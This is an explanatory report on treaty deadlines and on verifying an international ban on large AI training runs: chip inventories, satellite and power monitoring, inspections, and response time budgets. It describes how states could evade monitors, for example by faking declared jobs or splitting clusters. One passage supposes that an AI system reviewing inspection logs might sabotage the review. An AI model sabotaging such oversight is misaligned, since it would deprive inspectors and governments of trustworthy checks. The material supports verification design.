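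The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), requires the treaty organisation's head to notify the accused state of an inspection request within six hours. That state then has 72 hours to explain the suspicious event. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 members vote in favour. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could stay for 60 days, and a majority of the Council could extend the inspection by another 70.

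The voting rules matter more than the difference between a 12-hour and a 96-hour deadline. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, neither can vote, which leaves 39 voters under the Chemical Weapons Convention and 49 under the test ban treaty. A chemical inspection goes ahead if nine of those voters don't vote against it, whereas a nuclear inspection is blocked if 20 abstain or stay away. Governments that abstain to avoid offending anyone therefore help the inspectors under the first treaty and the accused state under the second.

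Once a test ban inspection has begun, inspectors report their progress within 25 days of the inspection's approval and continue unless a majority of the whole Council votes to stop them within 72 hours of the report.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers set a third kind of deadline, for access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days of the agency's request, the dispute passed to a Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union. The commission had seven days to decide how to resolve it, and Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. The commission could decide by consensus or by five votes out of eight, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block access if the other five members agreed. But the IAEA had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification before it could request access, and the deal set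 no deadline for that exchange.

These deadlines only cover the steps before a penalty. The chemical weapons council must review an inspection report as soon as it arrives, but the treaty sets no deadline for members to decide whether a violation occurred or what to do about it. The test ban treaty also sets no such deadline. The Iran deal had a separate procedure for penalties, known as snapback, under which old UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

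### The clocks that nobody started

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No state has requested the treaty's formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use either. Governments have preferred missions with mandates written for each case, in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain.

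Requesting a challenge inspection carries risks for the accuser. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may reveal an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can look innocent even if it has moved the evidence. The Council will also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may charge it for the inspection. A government worried about any of these risks can ask for talks instead. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more intimidating it is to use, because the first state to do so would be making an exceptional accusation.

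The United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets a week after the attack on Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection, partly because the choice of one target was questionable. An inspection could have tested that choice, but it might have taken longer than the strike took to launch, since the treaty's time limits allow eight and a half days plus travel.

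Disuse has practical effects too. The treaty requires members to name an airport or other entry point for inspectors, but 51 of the convention's 193 members had not done so by May 2025. Ninety-nine had given the OPCW neither a standing flight clearance nor a way to get one quickly, and 20 had not properly answered its questions about visas. A team that is meant to leave at once could lose days to paperwork. The OPCW also has trouble keeping experienced inspectors because most have to leave after seven years, although it can now rehire some.

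The test ban treaty's inspection deadlines have never applied because the treaty is not in force. Of the 44 states that must ratify it first, eight have never done so and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The treaty's organisation has practised inspections in large exercises. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that the procedure for asking a state to explain itself within 48 hours has had far less attention. These priorities are odd, because requesting an explanation takes fewer resources than an inspection and governments would probably do it first.

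An access deadline can also fail after someone triggers it. An agreement called the Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit some places on 24 hours' notice. In January 2020 the agency used it to request access to two sites in Iran. Iran refused, the agency's Board protested in June, and Iran relented in late August, seven months after the request. As far as the public record shows, nobody invoked the nuclear deal's 24-day procedure for such disputes.

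### Ten days to explain a poisoning

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and that only the Russian state could have done it. On 5 March 2026 they asked the OPCW's Executive Council to obtain an explanation from Russia.

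This request triggered three deadlines under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Council has 24 hours to forward it to the accused state. That state must answer within ten days of receiving it, as France (2026) reminded the Council, and the answer must reach the accusers within another 24 hours. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) dates Russia's answer to 13 March, eight days after the request and the last day of the Council's spring session.

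The deadline produced an answer from Russia, but the answer did not resolve the dispute. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026), Germany's deputy representative told the Council that Russia had blamed Western secret services for the poisoning. He called this nonsense and accused Russia of running a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, besides the one that produced the nerve agent Novichok.

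If the accusers find an answer inadequate, they can ask for more, and the Council may appoint experts to examine the evidence. The treaty sets no deadline for either step. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, the accusers can also request a special session of all the treaty's members. *OPCW's Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, the sixtieth day after the request. The next regular session opened 64 days later, on 7 July.

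At that session Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, rejected complaints that his government was refusing to cooperate. In RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026), a Russian state news report, he says that Russia gives all its explanations on time and in the same style as its opponents' questions, and complains that some delegations want a confession but offer no evidence. Russia did meet the March deadline, but although a treaty can require a prompt answer, the accused state still decides what to put in it.

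Nearly all the delay came before the request. The five governments spent about two years establishing how Navalny died, and Russia controlled the body and the place of death. They made the request, which started the deadline, within about three weeks of reaching their finding. Asking a question has few downsides for an accuser, so they had no strong reason to hesitate.

### Snapback in 2025

Under the snapback rule, if a party to the nuclear deal told the Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking it, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, the old sanctions came back. A permanent member that wanted them back could veto the resolution, but Russia and China could not use their vetoes to keep them lifted.

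Before going to the Council, the accuser had to use the deal's own dispute procedure, which allowed 15 days for the Joint Commission, 15 for foreign ministers or an advisory board, and five for a last discussion, unless the parties agreed to extend the talks. Without extensions, the longest route from complaint to sanctions was 65 days on paper, including 30 at the Council. That is about a week longer than a 58-day training run.

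Iran first exceeded the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on enriched uranium in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. Britain, France and Germany began the dispute procedure in January 2020. Within days the parties agreed they needed more time, and the three governments did not then take the dispute to the Security Council.

The seemingly automatic snapback deadline still depended on agreement about who could start it. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members objected that it was no longer a party to the deal, and the Council took no action.

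Over the next five years Iran enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and restricted inspections. The Europeans had several reasons to wait. They wanted to revive the deal, and talks to do so continued through 2021 and much of 2022. They could use snapback only once, after which they could no longer threaten to use it. Iran had also said it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they used it.

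The Europeans' right to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They notified the Security Council on 28 August, 51 days before that date and almost 74 months after Iran's first breach. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached an arrangement with the IAEA in September, but the Europeans thought it did not meet their conditions.

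A resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months got the same four votes. The sanctions returned on schedule on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Both proposals failed without a veto, although Iran's opponents knew they had three available.

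After Iran missed the deadline in 2006, the Security Council took 114 days to agree on its first sanctions. This time, the automatic rule restored the sanctions from six resolutions in 30 days, without needing the consent of Russia or China. The European Union brought back its own sanctions within two days. But Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, declared the return of the UN sanctions invalid and did not consider themselves bound by them, and the rule could not make them enforce the sanctions.

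The sanctions also came too late to stop the violation. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, after which inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In November the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran account for the material, and Iran responded by ending its September arrangement with the agency. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. On 11 March Rampling spoke at the OPCW about Iranian attacks across the Middle East.

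### Does a deadline only move the delay?

In the snapback case, governments hesitated for more than six years before starting a procedure that took thirty days. This suggests that a strict deadline can move the delay to an earlier stage, when governments decide whether to start the procedure. Challenge inspections seem to be an even stronger example, since the treaty allows a little over a week for the inspection and nobody has requested one in almost three decades.

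Governments also wait when there is no deadline. The United States took 17 months to raise the 9M729 missile with Russia, even though it did so privately and doing so set no deadline running. Under ordinary Security Council rules, the Europeans might have put off sanctions on Iran just as long, and Russia could then have vetoed them. The two years before the Navalny request went into gathering evidence, so the ten-day deadline does not explain that delay either.

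A better explanation is that governments hesitate over the consequences of starting a deadline. A request for an explanation commits the accuser to very little, and the five governments made theirs soon after reaching their finding. Snapback would restore a whole set of sanctions and could be used only once. Three or four cases are too few to establish this explanation, but the pattern fits the rule that a response needs more proof when a false accusation would do more harm.

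That rule gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In the earlier example, the suspicious site has a 5% prior probability of a violation and there is an independent alarm every two months. The first alarm justifies a modest step, such as a request for an explanation. If the deadline leads to automatic sanctions, and wrongful sanctions would do as much harm as a missed violation, a government must be 50% sure before acting, so it has to wait for the second alarm. The automatic penalty therefore starts two months later than the modest step would, even if every official behaves sensibly. It still saves time overall if the alternative is a negotiation like the one in 2006, which took almost four months.

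The Europeans finally started the snapback countdown because their right to use it was about to expire. An expiry date sets a deadline for deciding to start the process, which none of the inspection time limits does. An expiry date that comes too early could push governments to accuse a state before they have the evidence, and a patient violator can try to prolong talks until the date passes.

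## Could a covert training run be confirmed within weeks?

Inspectors could probably confirm a banned training run at a declared data centre within days, if they already had monitoring equipment or broad access there. A run on chips that a state left out of its reported inventory would take longer to confirm, because other governments would first have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies might find them within weeks if they were already watching the right building, but they might never find chips spread over enough small sites.

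*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. At declared data centres, inspectors check that owners reported their work accurately, that the treaty allows this work, and that nobody used the chips for anything else. Elsewhere, they have to establish that no large hidden cluster exists. A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

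### Misuse of a declared data centre

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 200,000 chips. It reports two legal jobs on 100,000 chips each, but the second job is fake and its chips are doing a banned training run. Monitoring equipment at the site produces attestations, which are tamper-evident records of what the chips have been doing.

Power sensors give the quickest check. If the owner had falsely reported half the site as idle, inspectors would notice the discrepancy almost at once, because 100,000 busy H100s draw about 70 megawatts. An invented job is harder to spot, since chips draw power whatever they compute. Baker and colleagues propose looking for work that seems needlessly slow, for more power use than the reported jobs need, and for power fluctuations that don't match those jobs.

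Network taps, devices that log a random sample of the data passing between chips, reveal how the chips work together. During training, chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights, which takes far more traffic than answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference to prevent misuse as well as detect it. In its example, a group of 128 chips has fast links within the group but very slow links to the rest of the data centre. Such groups could still answer questions but could not efficiently train a large model together.

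Inspectors can also repeat random stretches of the reported work by running the reported model, data and code again on a small, trusted cluster of computers. The inspectors make sure that nobody has tampered with the machines, and the owner controls what information leaves the room. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 17 hours to repeat a ten-minute stretch of work by 100,000 similar chips. Each stretch has an even chance of coming from the invented job, so inspectors who repeat five would have a 97% chance of exposing it within three and a half days.

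A smaller fraud takes longer to find but gains the violator less. If only 1% of the records were false, inspectors would need to check about 300 stretches for a 95% chance of finding a false one, which would take seven months on the same trusted cluster. But 1% of this site is 2,000 chips, which would need 40 years to complete a run of 10^27 operations.

These figures depend on a false record always failing the test. Even when the owner is honest, repeated work matches the original only approximately, so the test has to allow small differences. A dishonest owner might exploit that allowance to pass off results it never computed. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems. Honest sites will also produce mismatches, because faults waste computing time and staff make mistakes in their reports. An honest owner should be able to explain most of these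 from its logs within days.

The state could also expel the inspectors and start the run openly. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. Confirming a violation would then take hours, although nobody outside the state would know what the chips were computing. Such a rule is safer than guessing why a state obstructs inspectors, as governments did wrongly with Iraq.

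### What is ready now

Most of this monitoring equipment does not yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined state. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought governments could begin physical inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left. They estimated that engineers could design and test a more advanced device, a secure processor, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This processor could, for example, compare a chip's memory with its declared work. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, and they called the trusted computers for repeating work "a tall order".

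Little seems to have changed two years later. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 methods and still lists checks on what chips are doing among those that need significant research. The two-year estimate covered only the work itself, so the two years begin once someone funds it.

Baker and colleagues, writing in July 2025, expected states to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. They were most doubtful about security features built into the AI chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, and manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching separate devices to existing chips would avoid that expense, but both sides would have to check every design for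 hidden spying or sabotage.

All three papers describe whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work as ready or nearly ready. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher wrote one of the papers and co-wrote another.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, with access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, most of which the companies already keep. The inspectors would see trade secrets, but the article says both states can steal those anyway.

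The argument about speed is good, because an unexplained job on 100,000 chips should show up in a company's logs within a day, and an inspector could then ask about it in person. Scher and Thiergart also think that more access can often substitute for missing technology. But a government that still believes it can protect its companies' secrets will not accept the argument about theft. With such a government, confirmation within days will not be possible until there is equipment that can check the work without revealing it.

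### Counting the chips

None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Other governments would have to build a case from scattered evidence, most of which also has innocent explanations. The times below are rough estimates for a government that already knows what it is looking for.

| Evidence | What it can show | Time needed | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
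| Chip inventories and supply records | Chips are missing from the count | Months or years | Chips in transit, in storage or legally resold |
| Satellite images | A building has a data centre's cooling and power equipment | Days or weeks | A legal data centre, or a factory that needs cooling |
| Power use | A site draws a large, steady load | Days, if the utility helps | A cryptocurrency mine, smelter or chip factory |
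| Interviews | What researchers have worked on | Days or weeks | Nervousness, or secrecy about legal work |
| Whistleblowers | Where the project is and what it is for | One day, or never | A rumour, or a story invented out of spite |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has and how they are linked | Nine days or more | A legal cluster that somebody forgot to declare |

Even an improved chip inventory could miss a cluster capable of finishing a large training run in about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too and leave about a million unaccounted for, which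 they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^27 operations in 29 days.

The word "tracing" also overstates the evidence. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents, not individual chips. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it infers ownership from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and nobody has tracked the chips themselves to their data centers. The data do not show where the chips are or who uses them. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips, so the count must assign those to other owners.

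Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies could produce an inventory quickly if their governments demanded one. But the world total grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents grew at that rate through 2026 and the untraced share stayed the same, the untraced portion would rise from 4.5 million to almost 12 million.

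An inventory gap can stay unexplained for a long time. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China or to a legal destination, and Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled starts at zero. Even in ordinary business, companies often start using chips weeks or months after delivery.

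Trade statistics are even slower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though customs offices also classify goods differently. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the period ended.

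A treaty would improve on this by tracking every new chip from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart consider more promising than searching for secret buildings. Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the special memory they need, so inspectors could watch production closely and might notice a missing shipment within days. They would still have to search for any chips that a state hid before the treaty began.

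### Looking for the buildings

Modern AI data centres are easy to spot when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts recognise one from above by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They then look for building permits and company statements. In November 2025 Epoch AI had covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, the share that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. By September 2026 it had covered 86 sites with 44%. Its estimate for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

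Epoch AI, working mostly from public sources, tripled its coverage in about a year, while the total was growing quickly. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should do better. But Epoch AI was looking mainly for American data centres whose owners announce them and file permits, so its success is weak evidence about how easily an agency could find a building that a government wants to keep secret.

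Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from a small study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that it assumes nobody is concealing the site. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a developer actively conceals them.

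Even the 10-megawatt figure may be optimistic for some open sites. Epoch AI notes that standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips, which probably draw more than 10 megawatts. Its analysts also mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

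How much the small sites matter depends on the treaty's limit. Published proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The run times below use the same assumptions as the earlier run times.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Run of 10^27 | Run of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 8 years | 3 days |
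| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 79 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 790 years | 290 days |

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need 50 coordinated, undetected sites of 10,000 chips each to finish in 58 days. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, one site that looks like a hotel from above would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit falls, the search for hidden capacity is the first part of verification to become intractable. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones become more expensive, but neither becomes unworkable at any particular size. The search will therefore get harder over time, because governments will face pressure to lower the limit as training methods improve.

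Power records have similar weaknesses. A utility can easily see a new 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, draw power in the same way. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A one-megawatt load could also be a hospital, supermarket or cold store. Foreign governments also need the utility's help to see the records, and a state that is hiding a project is unlikely to allow it.

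Intercepted signals would probably reveal little about a training run, because the heaviest data traffic stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not find the site.

### Asking the people involved

Someone who worked on a covert training run could tell investigators about it in an afternoon, while satellites might never detect it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An informant in an authoritarian state might care more about asylum for their family.

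Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, few enough to keep track of. But a loyal participant may lie well, and polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening. A false story can be as damaging as silence, as American agencies learned after believing the informant Curveball's claims about Iraqi weapons laboratories.

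Witnesses may become scarcer as AI systems take over more of the research. AI systems already do part of it at leading companies, and Scher expects that share to grow within several years. If they eventually do nearly all of it, a secret project would need chips and a few guards and technicians, leaving few people to interview or recruit.

An inspection can settle whether a particular building contains AI chips. Under the challenge inspection rules for chemical weapons, inspectors would be in and out in about eight and a half days, plus travel. If a tip or an image has already singled out a building, fresh images and a search of supply records might take another two or three weeks. Confirmation could therefore take four to six weeks in all, provided the host let inspectors in on time. A host that bargained over access, as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri, could extend that to most of a year.

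### What was the cluster computing?

Finding a data centre does not prove that anyone used it for a banned run, which is hard to establish even at sites that nobody is hiding. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and has 170 megawatts to power them. From an image of 18 August 2026, Epoch AI could tell that one building was operating, partly because moving fans left coloured traces, but the fans would turn for any kind of work. For another large site in the region, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips.

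A large cluster may not be training anything. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and has no current plans to train models on them. Satellite images could not confirm this use or reveal a later switch to training. Even evidence that a cluster had trained a model would not by itself show a violation, because some training is innocent. Google and Meta, for example, use large models to recommend posts and advertisements.

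Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out a suspected site. In 30 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform at most about 5 × 10^26 8-bit operations, even at their full theoretical speed. If satellite images show that a site of that size opened a month ago, it cannot have completed a training run of 10^27 operations by itself. After 300 days it could have, but the chips could also have spent that time answering users' questions, so the calculation alone cannot confirm a violation.

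Inspectors inside the building can count the chips, examine the links between them and ask for logs, code and saved versions of the model. If the owner hands over the saved versions, inspectors can repeat parts of the training from one version to the next and show that it took place. But the chips' working memory empties when the power goes off, and an undeclared site has no monitoring equipment to keep a record. If the owner has also erased the storage, they can give almost any account of what the chips were used for. Investigators would then have to reconstruct the work from staff interviews, electricity bills and purchase records, which could take months.

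A treaty could avoid most of this delay by making an undeclared cluster a violation, whatever it computed. Inspectors would only have to count chips, which takes days. The ABM Treaty's rule on radar locations worked this way. But a company that forgot some paperwork would also put its country in breach, so the treaty would need a minimum cluster size and a short period for correcting honest mistakes.

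The accused government might still blame a company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that failed to report a large cluster would then have to explain why it did not know.

### Does AI analysis speed things up?

AI analysis would probably help most at declared sites. Inspectors there could have an AI system read millions of lines of code and logs and pass on only the entries that suggest a violation. This would save weeks of reading and expose fewer trade secrets to human inspectors. Mistakes would do fairly little harm, since somebody on site could check a suspicious entry the same day. Scher warns that the owner might trick the reviewing system, or that the system might try to sabotage the review, so inspectors would still need to examine a sample by hand.

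A worldwide search is less promising, because almost all the sites searched would be compliant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If ten of 30,000 sites hid a violation, an AI system that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of compliant sites would produce nine correct alarms and about 300 false ones. A flagged site would have a 3% chance of hiding a violation, compared with 32% after one alarm in the earlier example, where one site in 20 hid a violation.

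If each of those 309 alarms took an analyst two days to check, a team of ten would need 62 days, slightly longer than the 58-day training run. AI systems could cut the reading to hours by comparing each site with permits, company records and older images. But they would save little time when analysts are waiting for a new satellite image or for a utility to release its records.

Faster analysis can also make weak evidence look stronger. Two AI systems that study the same photograph are not independent sources, especially if trained on similar data. Both may mistake the same cold store for a data centre, so an agency should not count their agreement as separate confirmation. Agencies can test for shared errors by giving both systems images of buildings whose use is already known and checking how often they make the same mistake.

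Other governments also have to accept the result. An ally cannot easily judge an AI system's estimate that a building is 90% likely to contain a banned cluster unless the accuser is willing to release the photographs, shipping records and power readings behind it.

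## Could governments decide and respond within weeks?

Governments could get through the four political stages in about ten weeks if they agreed in advance what counts as a breach, who sees the evidence, how long the accused has to answer and what happens after that. Several groups have proposed such rules for AI since late 2025, but none has a convincing way to enforce them against the United States or China.

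### A worked time budget

Suppose a state secretly starts a 26-week training run, long enough for about 160,000 H100-equivalents to perform 10^27 operations at the speeds assumed earlier. Another state detects the run six weeks after it starts. The times allowed below are illustrative targets for well-prepared governments, and no government has met all of them in a single case.

| Step | Weeks allowed | Weeks since the run began | A past case for comparison |
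|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | | 6 | |
| Confirmation | 4 | 10 | Ten months at Kumchang-ri |
| Decision within the government | 2 | 12 | Six months from detection to a hedged charge over Krasnoyarsk |
| Talks with allies | 2 | 14 | 12 weeks over al-Kibar |
| Confrontation | 2 | 16 | Eight days for Russia to answer about Navalny's death |
| Decision by an institution | 4 | 20 | 30 days for snapback |
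| Response takes effect | 4 | 24 | Eight months until Washington saw the Soviets start dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar |

The steps take 18 of the remaining 20 weeks, so the response takes effect two weeks before the run ends. In the timely-warning inequality, D is 6 weeks, L is 14, E is 4 and R is 26.

If detection comes in week 12, only 14 weeks of the run remain and the response arrives four weeks late. Consulting allies while the accuser's own ministries are still deciding would make the response two weeks late instead. Also asking the accused for an explanation during the confirmation stage would save another two weeks, but the response would still arrive only as the run finished.

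Even the successful version has little room for error. If each of the six steps independently had an 80% chance of finishing on time, all six would do so only 26% of the time. The two spare weeks would cover a short overrun, but not months of bargaining over access like North Korea's. A violator stopped in week 24 also keeps a model with 92% of its planned training. An early measure that only interrupts the run may therefore be more useful than a final one that arrives just in time.

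### Deciding beforehand what counts as a breach

The United States spent years deciding whether the 9M729 missile broke the INF Treaty and then how to respond. Daley wants the parties to an AI agreement to settle both matters when they negotiate it, by defining a significant breach and its consequences. In his example, the United States and China must declare any training run above a set size before it starts, and failing to do so is a violation. Ministries would then have to decide only whether the run exceeded that size and whether the other side had declared it, not what the model was for.

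A much stricter version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, in a monitored facility.

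Two of the draft's definitions would save time in an argument between ministries. The first counts any unauthorised work beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. American analysts spent more than seven years assessing intent at Yongbyon. Under the second, inspectors count operations both in the developer's number format and as their 16-bit equivalent and use the higher total, so a state that had trained in 8-bit numbers could not spend a month disputing the count.

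But a violator can also use a precise definition to stay just inside it. The MIRI draft originally defined a cluster by its computing speed and network connections. About five months later, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reported that an evader could spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny doing anything prohibited. MIRI's remedy was to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. An evader would then need five times as many sites, at nearly double the cost.

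Amending a treaty can take years, so Scher and colleagues' draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limit or the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. This is a sensible way to close loopholes, though a state should not face penalties for chips that were legal until the day before the change.

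Preparing responses in advance is harder to put in a treaty, because each government has to do it internally. A ministry could write a plan that matches measures to findings, such as requesting an inspection if 10,000 chips are missing, and inform its legislature. A president could still ignore the plan, but officials would not have to start designing a response after the finding, as they did over the 9M729. Governments could plausibly make the internal decision in two weeks only if that work is already done.

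### Showing allies the data before there is a charge

If allied analysts received the same monitoring data as the accusing government from the start, they would not have to wait for its agencies to clear evidence for release. A standing joint team would also know how far to trust each sensor, because its members would have seen the sensor's past false alarms.

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, which also run their own verification efforts. Other members have no such right, although the two may invite selected governments into their discussions and show them sensitive information. This suits two rivals checking on each other, but it could slow penalties. For instance, Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so halting deliveries would need its help, and its officials might be seeing the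 evidence for the first time.

A new international organisation could share data more widely. In June 2026, Uppsala University published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Multilateral treaties used an institution's own inspectors 47% of the time, compared with 5% for bilateral treaties. Institutions were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers argue that governments cannot easily dismiss a neutral staff's findings as political. They want this staff to watch power grids, chip exports and cloud computing continuously, and to send inspectors when something looks odd.

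Their proposal came out of a two-day research event and is a sketch rather than a draft treaty, but it raises a practical problem that others overlook. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An organisation that cannot hire people who understand training logs will not analyse them in two weeks. Competitive salaries would be manageable, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, compared with $4.8 billion for 160,000 H100s at $30,000 each. The pay rules of international bodies are more likely to be the obstacle.

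Sharing data also gives away secrets. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a company runs experiments, and that future AI systems may extract more from stored data than anyone can today. A state that fears this will hand over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side then demands more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, an approach he calls filterability. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined government.

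Governments could limit the damage by sharing answers rather than raw data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that another state can check. Shih and colleagues discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and they want both countries to trust research on these tools. A claim such as "no run at this site exceeded the limit" would take an ally less time to assess than a file of intercepts and photographs. If both countries had helped to build the test, neither could easily dismiss a failed result as a foreign invention. But Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity, so allies would still depend on ordinary intelligence for some time.

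### A channel with a time limit

The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments spread quickly. They think even five days may be too long.

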